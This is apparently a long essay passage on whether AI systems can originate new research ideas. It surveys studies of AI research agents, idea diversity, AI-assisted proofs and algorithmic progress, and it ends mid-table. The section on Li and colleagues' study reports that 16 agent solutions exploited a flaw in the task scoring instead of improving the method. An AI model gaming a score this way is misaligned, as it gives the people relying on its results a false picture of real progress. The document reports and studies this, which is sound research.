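Wolf suggests testing a model on a modern equivalent of special relativity, a recent discovery absent from its training data, to see whether it starts generating the right questions. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has proposed a historical version, in which a model trained only on knowledge from before 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

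For special relativity, the training-data cut-off could be 1904. A model that can only patch existing theories should produce proposals like Lorentz's, which kept the ether by assuming that objects shrink as they move through it, but a model capable of a leap might produce a proposal for physics without an ether.

The test is hard to run. Far less text exists from before 1905 than today's models train on, so the model would be weaker in every way, and its failure might reflect that. Later knowledge could leak in through modern editions of old books. The person writing the questions could also give away most of the leap, for example by asking "What if there is no ether?"

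A fair test would also make the model choose its own best answer, since Einstein had to recognise relativity himself. Otherwise, if a laboratory ran the model a million times, one answer might resemble relativity, and an examiner who already knows the theory would spot it.

Passing this test would be strong evidence that AI can make conceptual leaps, but failing it would be only weak evidence that AI can't, because nearly every physicist alive in 1905 failed it too.

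Testing a model on discoveries made after its training, as Wolf suggests, avoids the shortage of old text. Owen and Bye ran a small test of this kind, in which agents achieved at most 15% of the gain from a training technique they had never seen. But they told the agents what to improve, whereas Wolf wants to know whether AI can find the question itself.

### What AI invents when it does AI research

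Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison of models with hired experts at designing experiments also measured originality. Claude Fable 5.0, which could search the literature online, sorted 540 of the final submissions from 18 models into four classes. It was given up to 100 turns for each. Jaffe and Sherburn also had the experts' submissions classified:

| Class | What the submission does | Share of experts' submissions |
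|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with new settings | 20% |
| Composed | Joins published components in a new way | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of a published component | 8% |
| Invented | Contains a component with no precedent | 0% |

None of the 540 AI submissions was an invention, nor was any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful tenth of runs. Submissions did make more ambitious changes as the models improved. Most submissions from runs less than half as efficient as the human baseline were tuned, while most from more efficient runs were composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one modified submission out of 30.

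The human sample is too small to show that people and AI are equally uninventive. If experts invented something in one attempt out of twenty, there would still be a 29% chance of seeing no inventions in 24 attempts. At the same rate, 540 AI attempts should have produced about 27 inventions. So the models very probably invent less often than one attempt in twenty on these tasks, but we can't tell whether the experts do too. The tasks also give people and AI little reason to invent, because with 40 hours on one chip and a clear score, combining methods that already work is safer than trying something with no precedent.

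A broader study, *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found a few exceptions. It tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 36 tasks such as developing models, speeding up software and writing code for chips. Each model tried each task three times, with between 2 and 12 hours per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 then classified the best of each three attempts, 252 solutions in all, and the researchers checked by hand every one it labelled novel.

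Only three solutions still counted as novel approaches, while 111 added several established techniques to a standard method. One of the three came from Kimi-K2.7-Code, which had to predict the next frame of a video. Its solution estimated how the parts of the picture were moving and then corrected the remaining error. All the components were familiar, and the novelty was in seeing that they suited the problem. Li and colleagues found the same in the other two cases. In Boden's terms, all three were good combinations rather than transformations.

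The three solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reached the highest scores but produced none of the three. Three cases are too few to show that skill and novelty are unrelated, but they don't suggest that better optimisers are more original. It is also hard to say whether three in 252 is low without a comparable figure for people.

Another 16 solutions exploited a flaw in the scoring. So when agents departed from standard techniques, they were far more likely to have found a loophole than a new method. Li and colleagues warn that stronger pressure to raise the same scores may lead agents to exploit more loopholes instead of doing better research, which supports Raileanu's argument about rewards.

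Agents sometimes make bigger changes when prompted to. Li and colleagues tested a setup that reminded an agent, after every five saved versions, to consider whether it was stuck and needed a larger structural change. On one task the agent then stopped refining its Python program and rewrote it in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. This was the kind of step back that Wolf says models don't take, though moving to a faster programming language is not a new concept.

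### Ideas that looked better on paper

Tasks with a fixed score may hide originality because they leave little room for it. Chenglei Si and his colleagues at Stanford set a more open task, asking researchers and an AI agent for new project ideas about language models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the researchers'.

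A second study tested whether this lead would last. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers, let them choose topics, and randomly assigned each of them an idea without revealing its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Then 58 experts reviewed the 24 AI projects and 19 human ones, again without knowing which were which. The average scores out of 10 were:

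| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with slightly lower scores, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance.

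Reviewers could only guess how effective an idea would be until they saw the results. The agent's tournament may have made the drop worse, because it selected ideas that read well as proposals. After execution, the AI ideas scored about the same for novelty as the researchers' ideas, so the study does not show that they were less original. The reviewers seem to have first mistaken ordinary ideas for unusually novel ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and newer models may do better, but any claim of novelty based only on reading proposals has the same weakness.

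### Six days with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to Wolf's test by using two papers that were not yet public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing for a leading conference.

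They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without help. Originality was not the papers' worst failing. One scored 3 out of 4 for it, its highest mark in any category, and the other scored 2.

The agent had proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. But it tested them on small datasets, some of them artificial, and took the negative results as real findings. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and left more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers rejected its drafts over dozens of rounds, often for reasons the human authors also gave later. The agent responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.

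A new framework often does badly in its first tests, so an AI agent that drops an ambitious idea after one weak experiment will throw away good conceptual leaps along with bad ones. More persistence and better tests might therefore help as much as more imagination.

There were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. The experiment matches one described in Nature's *AI isn't ready to research itself* (2026), in which an agent developed ideas from two computer-science papers but did not impress their authors.

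### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics gives a very different impression. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, describes precisely how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two Lean organisations confirmed the next day that it was correct. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

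On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 problems, of which the model fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for exceptions. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a solution to an operator algebra problem open since the 1940s.

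On the same day, OpenAI published faster methods for multiplying large numbers and for computing the Fourier transform, a widely used calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard Fourier method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* data points, and OpenAI's takes very slightly fewer.

Experts had widely believed that *n* log *n* was the best possible for multiplication. AI can therefore overturn an accepted belief, which is one of the things Wolf wanted from it, but it did so on a question people had already asked.

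### Were the ideas new?

In 2025 Wolf was already convinced that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but he said this would not be a paradigm shift. By his standard, even proving the Riemann hypothesis would amount to answering a very hard exam question. But he also wrote that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts, which is no longer a reasonable description of them.

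Mathematicians had good reason to expect that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require a conceptual leap. In March, Terence Tao of UCLA said they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He later suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

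Nobody can yet say whether the proof contains a conceptual leap or only recombines existing ideas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, James Maynard of Oxford said it was too early to know how much was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. His colleague Jonathan Keating thought at first glance that the ingredients were completely different from those in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The October proof contained many familiar ideas that, he said, people had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

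Alpöge describes both recombination and surprise in a note that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He says the work began by combining two different ideas from a simplified setting, one of them already new. The argument derives from the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related result. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that, for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, or a thousand links for a million numbers. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

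Adapting an old method to a setting where it seemed impossible could be exploration or transformation, depending on how much of the old framework survives. Credit is also hard to divide, because Alpöge chose the approach and Claude then went beyond him. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

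A smaller result from August is hard to classify as either a conceptual leap or recombination. Claude tried more than 600 approaches to the Riemann hypothesis without proving it, but made progress on a related problem. Maynard told Scientific American that this problem had needed a real new idea, which Claude seemed to have provided. Anthropic described the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then found a more intuitive proof and extended the result.

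Mathematicians also value theory building, the creation of concepts that explain why results are true. Negative numbers are a simple example, since nobody can subtract three from two without them. AI has not clearly built theory in this sense, and it might be hard to notice if it had. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but don't know what it is.

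The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can do original work, but weak evidence that it can transform a field. They also suggest that experts overestimate how often solving a hard problem requires transforming the field. If familiar ideas were enough to prove quasi-Riemann, which Keating never expected to see proved in his lifetime, then recombination can solve much harder problems than most people assumed.

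### From proofs to AI research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including making better AI. Understanding AI describes this as possible but suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

The biggest difference between mathematics and AI research is again the resources needed to check an idea. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program at the core of Lean applies basic axioms to make sure an argument has no gaps. Testing a bad idea in AI research, however, may use up chips that someone else needs.

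How much this matters depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose a model needs 600 attempts to find one good idea, about the number of unsuccessful approaches Claude tried in the summer. If each test takes 40 hours on one chip, at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, all 600 cost $60,000, a small expense for a large laboratory. If each idea can only be tested in a million-dollar training run, the 600 tests cost $600 million. The method that worked in mathematics should therefore transfer much more easily to ideas that can be tested on small models.

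Experiments also give less certain answers than proofs. If one idea in 600 is good and a noisy test wrongly passes 5% of the others, about 30 bad ideas will pass along with it. The laboratory must then run further tests or use judgement to find the good one. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

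Mathematics also has a long list of known questions. Mathematicians had already stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely and agreed that it was important, so Claude did not have to find it. AI research has some questions of this kind, such as how to do a standard calculation in fewer steps, and AI may answer many of them soon. But researchers have not agreed on what would count as an answer to a question like "why do larger models learn this skill and smaller ones not?", and deciding that is part of the research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents struggled with this kind of work.

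AI research is easier than mathematics in one respect. A company can use a training method without knowing why it works, whereas a mathematician who cannot understand a proof has missed much of what she wanted from it. The company needs an explanation mainly when it has to predict whether the method will still work in a much larger model.

There is little direct evidence yet about how much carries over. In the month of the Riemann proof, the leading models Epoch tested were still reusing existing ideas on research tasks. But Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic has given that version an open-ended research question and published the result.

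Laboratories may also be able to train agents to transfer their skills to new problems. Raileanu's team built DiscoBench, a system that can generate more than 400 million different AI research tasks, such as designing a better optimiser or a better measure of error for training. Agents that trained on more varied tasks did better on problems they had not seen. Such training could make agents much better at exploring and combining ideas. But each task comes with a measure of success, so the agents get no practice at deciding what to measure.

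## Does AI pull research ideas toward the average?

A system that only recombines existing ideas could still do a lot for a field if it tried very different combinations. Messeri and Crockett worry that AI will instead leave science with fewer kinds of ideas. Their worry contains two claims, and people often use evidence for one to support the other.

One claim is that AI's own ideas are too much alike, and another is that researchers who rely on AI become more alike. Either could be true without the other. If researchers use AI only to write code, their own ideas may stay as varied as before, even if AI's ideas are all alike. Researchers could also converge without AI ever suggesting an idea, for example if everyone moved to the problems on which AI tools work best.

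The evidence for the claim about AI is fairly good, although most of it comes from models below the frontier. The evidence for the claim about people is weaker, and hardly any of it concerns AI researchers.

### Why models give typical answers

A language model starts by learning to predict human-written text. If 50% of the papers on a problem take one approach, 30% take another and 20% take a third, a model that predicts well will suggest the three approaches in about those proportions. At this stage, its suggestions are no narrower than the literature, but it is very unlikely to suggest an approach that nobody has written about.

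Companies then train the model to give answers that people rate highly. This roughly multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its rating. If raters prefer familiar answers, common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely. Suppose training cubes each probability and then rescales them to add up to 100%. The three approaches now come up 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. This is the same as lowering the temperature, which helped the chess models but makes unusual ideas harder to find.

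Many people also consult the same few models. Two researchers who separately ask the original model for an approach get the same one 38% of the time, and this rises to 64% after the model's extra training. Neither would notice a problem, because each answer may be good.

The evidence about raters is indirect. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists were more willing to take up AI-generated ideas that resembled their own, even though they considered those ideas less novel. The people who rate answers for AI companies may have different tastes from those scientists. Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers can also make a model's attempts more alike, so human ratings are not the only possible cause.

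### How similar AI's ideas are

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas with human papers in 12 fields. Tang and Yang gave agents the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for a novel idea. Most of the agents could also search for more literature. To measure how different two ideas were, they converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the distance between the lists, which is 0 for identical ideas.

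| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The human papers in the first row are the starting papers. In the other two rows, they are later papers that cite at least one starting paper.

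Using several models made the ideas only a little more varied. Ideas from different models were on average 0.570 apart, which closes about a third of the gap with people. About 90% of the agents' ideas used a method that was not in the five papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new research question.

The task probably explains some of these gaps. An idea that has to draw on five papers will tend to fall between them, whereas the researchers who wrote them started from their own data, equipment and failed experiments. A later paper also counted as a follow-on if it cited just one of the five, perhaps in passing, so it could easily be about something else.

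Another weakness is that the study mostly used models that are small by current standards. Four of the five had between 8 and 35 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accounted for only about 1% of the runs. But GPT-5.4's ideas were even narrower than the small models', scoring 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. Its ideas did fall in areas where papers attract about as many citations as the human follow-on work, unlike those of the other four models. Both measures are rough, but the second suggests that GPT-5.4 had better ideas than the small models.

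Tang and Yang found the same pattern in computer science as in most other fields, but the areas they studied there included error-correcting codes and image fusion, which are not closely related to the work of a frontier laboratory. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied work closer to AI research in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal Nature Communications. For each paper, they collected four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to its idea, and asked nine models for a new idea based on them.

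Only 12% of the human ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. For two models examined more closely, the most typical proposal was to integrate one thing with another. People were about ten times as likely as those models to propose replacing something, such as a component that often fails. The two models' ideas also resembled each other more than either model's resembled the human idea. The request for gaps across several papers in the instructions may have encouraged the models to combine work, but they still favored doing so when Chen and colleagues reworded the instructions.

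Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were slightly more specific than the human ones, but they leaned just as clearly towards connecting things. So a model's ideas can each be as good as a person's and yet together span a narrower range. A laboratory that judges its AI system one idea at a time would not notice this.

### Does longer thinking widen the range?

Bao and colleagues had 26 AI models generate hypotheses from the background and central puzzle of each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, without showing them the authors' own hypotheses. They invited the preprints' authors to judge the results, and 6,749 scientists rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would want to adopt the idea.

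Ordinary chat models produced very similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced a wider range and differed more from one another. The comparison with the scientists' own hypotheses did not establish whether reasoning models ranged as widely as people.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they switched on extended thinking in two models. The share of ideas about connecting separate lines of work rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

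These results can both be right. Bao and colleagues compared different models, which may differ in more than reasoning, and measured how much the ideas differed in meaning. Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself and counted types of idea. A model that proposes linking robotics to memory research, and then chemistry to statistics, has changed the subject but used the same approach of linking two fields. Longer thinking may therefore vary the subject more than the approach, though two models are too few to establish this.

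Reasoning did not help with null hypotheses, which state that one thing has no effect on another. Scientists seldom proposed them, and every model, including agents that could search the web, proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the literature, which contains few examples of the reasoning that leads someone to expect no effect because journals prefer positive results and scientists leave their failures unpublished.

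A similar claim in AI research would be that some standard component does nothing useful. "Attention Is All You Need" made this kind of claim when it introduced the transformer, which dropped the recurrent part of earlier models. An AI researcher that rarely questioned whether components were needed would keep adding parts and miss chances to remove them. But the survey left out arXiv, where most AI papers first appear, so it doesn't show whether models have the same blind spot in AI research.

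### Do researchers who use AI become more alike?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest study of the claim about people, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. But in samples of papers from the same field, the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers were concentrating on popular results without building on each other's work.

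On this account, individual scientists gain by using AI while science as a whole loses variety. The loss is less certain than the gain. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and the study compares them with other papers rather than comparing science before and after AI. Papers that share any tool, such as an electron microscope, may well cover a narrower range of topics than papers in general. If the AI papers were added to the others rather than replacing them, science as a whole may not have narrowed. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

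The study also provides little evidence about chatbots, because most of the AI papers used older methods, such as networks that classify images, which cannot suggest a research idea. The amount of available data best explained where scientists used AI. So the most likely cause of the narrowing is that AI drew scientists towards problems with plenty of data, which would happen even if every scientist had different ideas.

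*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher for novelty and citations, though the result depended on how they used it. This need not contradict the narrowing. If fifty biologists apply the same new technique to neighbouring problems, each paper may contain a combination new to biology, even though the fifty papers are much alike.

Bao and colleagues also examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share reporting only positive findings had been falling, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In medicine, the range of topics at first grew faster and then shrank. The timing fits the claim about people, but the COVID-19 pandemic, which had changed what many medical researchers studied, was also easing during this period.

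None of this work covers AI researchers directly. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study the use of AI rather than its invention. The effect on AI researchers could be larger, because they use models for much more of their work than most scientists, and colleagues at one laboratory mostly use the same model. It could also be smaller, because their experiments give quick results that can correct a shared mistake. A laboratory could test this by letting a random half of its teams use AI when choosing projects, then comparing the range of projects each half proposes.

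### How people acquire unusual intuitions

Researchers probably acquire some of their unusual intuitions by struggling with hard problems for years. If AI solves the problems students used to learn from, fewer people may develop an independent way of thinking. This would reduce the variety in research ideas even if nobody copied an idea from a chatbot.

Mathematics is the place to look for early signs, because AI has advanced so quickly there. In October 2026, Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff of MIT published a survey of 268 early-career mathematicians, most of them graduate students. About 70% said their chances of staying in the field had fallen since mid-July, and 9% said they had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. The Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak reported that 76.5% had become less keen to work on hard problems, and that some now hesitated to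 share unfinished research. Almost all the respondents answered before OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts.

Respondents may not do what they expect to do, and worried mathematicians may have been more likely to answer the survey. We also can't tell from it whether those who leave will be more or less original than those who stay. Opinion had been more mixed in the summer. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at a conference in July, many of whom were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work in the near future.

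Students who stay may also learn less. In The Indian Express's *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*, Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science worries that students could use AI to get publishable results without becoming good at solving problems. Twenty-five leading mathematicians, in an open letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, fear losing the "human transmission chain" through which mathematicians take up ideas and develop them. Etingof (2026), however, writes in *Use of AI in mathematical research* that AI can be either very productive or very counterproductive for beginners.

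Hao and colleagues found that, in the natural sciences, teams on papers that used AI had an average of 2.0 junior scientists, compared with 2.9 on other papers. That is 31% fewer, while the number of established scientists was only 11% lower. If AI laboratories follow the same pattern, fewer beginners will pick up research taste by working beside someone who has it. However, junior scientists who used AI led projects 1.4 years sooner than those who did not, so they started choosing problems earlier.

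Any such loss would affect AI progress slowly. Most of today's first-year students would not have directed research at a large laboratory until the 2030s, after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The loss would matter most if AI did not develop research taste and the field still relied on people for it.

### People also prefer safe ideas

Researchers working without AI also tend to favour safe ideas. Bao and colleagues analysed which hypotheses scientists wanted to adopt and found that a one-point rise in an idea's perceived probability of being true counted about two and a half times as much as a one-point rise in its novelty. The preference for probable ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, possibly because failed experiments are expensive there. If scientists reject most unusual ideas anyway, AI may not much reduce the number they pursue.

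This reply only partly succeeds, because variety in a field depends on differences between people at least as much as on their boldness. A thousand cautious researchers with different training, colleagues and past failures will consider different ideas safe. If they all ask the same cautious model, they will get much the same safe ideas.

The scientists' ratings might help train less cautious AI systems. Bao and colleagues used them to train a 14-billion-parameter reward model, which scores ideas and can guide the training of other models. In 69% of pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one that a scientist had rated more novel, while existing automated judges did little better than chance. For comparison, two reviewers of the same conference papers agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time, though that is a different task.

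The reward model scores novelty, feasibility and probability separately, so a developer could weight novelty more heavily than scientists do. Training a model only to propose ideas that scientists say they would adopt would teach it their preference for ideas like their own. Even if novelty is rewarded, a model may find one formula that always scores well and use it every time.

### Asking for variety

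Some of the sameness comes from how people ask AI for ideas. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) broke down 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring "idea atoms", such as a training technique or a way of evaluating a model. They then had several systems choose 300 combinations of three atoms, each of which a language model could turn into a research proposal.

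To measure variety, they calculated how many completely different ideas would be as diverse as each set of 300:

| How the 300 combinations were chosen | Equivalent number of distinct ideas |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in 300 separate requests | 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 300 separate requests | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in one request | 183 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, all in one request | 198 |
| The researchers' own search method | 225 |
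| At random | 250 |

Asking Claude for all 300 ideas in one request more than tripled their variety, because its earlier suggestions were in its context. This achieved most of what the special search method did. But nobody rated these ideas for quality, which might fall as the list gets longer.

Asking for ideas together helps a laboratory more than it helps a field. A laboratory that wants 300 ideas from its own system can ask for them all at once. But 300 researchers in different places who each ask for one idea are making 300 separate requests, and none of them can see what the others got. With Claude, their 300 ideas would have the variety of 57. Sharing a list of what others are already working on would help, but competing companies are unlikely to do that.

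The search method looks for combinations that make sense but that few people are likely to think of. One small model learns from published papers which atoms go together (coherence). Another learns from researchers' past work which combinations someone in the field is well placed to propose, and so which ones are out of reach (unavailability). After putting both on the same scale, Artiles and colleagues ranked all 3.35 million possible combinations by

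score = (1 − *β*) × coherence + *β* × unavailability

A *β* of 0 gives the combinations most like existing papers, and a *β* of 1 gives those that researchers are least likely to reach. Human raters gave ideas generated with a *β* of 0.7 an average score of 4.03, the same as Claude's ideas. But they rated only ten ideas from each source, and random combinations scored nearly as high, at 3.75.

Artiles and colleagues also trained the method on papers from before 2025 and checked whether its 10,000 top-ranked combinations appeared in papers from 2025. With *β* at 0.4, 40 of the combinations appeared in 2025 papers and in no earlier ones, compared with about 12 expected by chance. With *β* at 0.6, closer to the value used to generate the ideas, 16 did. This low number leaves little evidence that the strangest suggestions are any good, though it is not a failure, because a method that looks for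 ideas people will not think of should rarely match the next year's papers.

An agent turned some of the ideas into experiments and reports. Only two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but eight of the ten final reports were. None of the search method's ten ideas shifted to interpretability. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that an agent can develop an unusual idea without changing its topic, though it may steer more ordinary ideas towards a fashionable topic.

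The method can only combine existing atoms, so it can produce more varied combinations but no new concepts. Two of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas.

### Testing odd hunches

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, suggests another way AI could increase variety. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (2026), he describes giving a small Gemini model some experiments that would have taken him or a student a day or two. It finished them in fifteen minutes for less than a dollar. He thinks agents could let people explore more ideas in parallel, so they would no longer need to publish a mediocre result just because they had spent a year on it.

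Fast tests are especially useful for long shots. Suppose an odd hunch has a 2% chance of working. A researcher who needs two weeks to test each one would need almost two years to test fifty, and would still have a 36% chance of finding nothing. Few people would risk their career on that. If an agent can run each test in a day, all fifty take less than two months, and the researcher can run them alongside a safer project.

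This works only for hunches that a small experiment can test. Raffel adds that compute must be available. At a large laboratory, odd hunches would compete for chips with projects that managers already believe in.

Agents also reduce the work needed for safe projects. Raffel expects a flood of mediocre papers before standards rise, if they rise at all. Researchers may spend the time they save on stranger ideas or on more of the same, depending on what their employers and reviewers reward.

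Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, explore this choice with an economic model of competing firms. At first, handing more research tasks to AI leads firms to combine more distant ideas, because AI gives them access to unfamiliar fields. Beyond some point they retreat to small improvements, and under full automation they stop reaching for distant ideas altogether. In the model, AI's power to help research is proportional to

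*α*^*κ* × (1 − *α*)^(1 − *κ*)

where *α* is the share of tasks that AI does and *κ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *κ* at 0.5, this is highest when AI does half the tasks, and it falls to zero when AI does all of them, however capable the AI is. The bleak result for full automation therefore follows from assuming that AI cannot do original research without people, which is the very point in dispute.

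## Does AI progress depend on breakthroughs?

If AI rarely comes up with new concepts, how much AI progress slows depends on how much it needs large new ideas. Competent agents can supply the improvements if progress is the sum of many small ones, but if it depends on a few breakthroughs, a laboratory could run a million competent agents and still wait years for the next breakthrough.

The size of the total gain does not show whether AI progress depends on breakthroughs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. Either about 660 speed-ups of 1% each or three ninefold speed-ups would produce that drop.

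AI companies seem to find both small and large improvements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that companies frequently find improvements that cut the compute they need by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by 2, and once in a while by 10. If the savings multiplied perfectly, 13 of the smallest improvements would cut compute about as much as one tenfold improvement.

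### What fell 700-fold

The 700-fold figure is for training time on the same hardware, which can fall even if the amount of computing does not. METR (2026) cites two analyses in which the number of arithmetic operations fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. The rest of the speed-up came from doing the arithmetic faster, for example by using less precise numbers. Algorithmic progress in the strict sense was therefore much smaller than 700-fold. The figure also leaves out the best-known breakthrough, the transformer, because GPT-2 was already one.

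Much of the progress since 2019 may have come from better training text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that paired model designs with text collections, both from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on each pair and tested them on fairly easy questions. Newer text cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

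This is encouraging for anyone relying on competent agents. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training on different text and comparing the results. But large models may gain less from carefully filtered text than small ones do. The comparison also undervalues work on model design, much of which made very large training runs possible.

### Gains that grow with scale

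Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied progress since 2012, when the leading design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. They first measured how much compute each newer component of the transformer saved on its own in reaching the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

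The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, they implied that a modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. If Amodei's small improvements overlapped as much, a laboratory would need about 19 of them, instead of 13, to match one tenfold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at increasing sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. An advantage like this keeps growing as compute increases, even if nobody has another idea after the design is invented. If it doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, five such increases would make it 32 times as large.

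Extending the trend to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives these savings:

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
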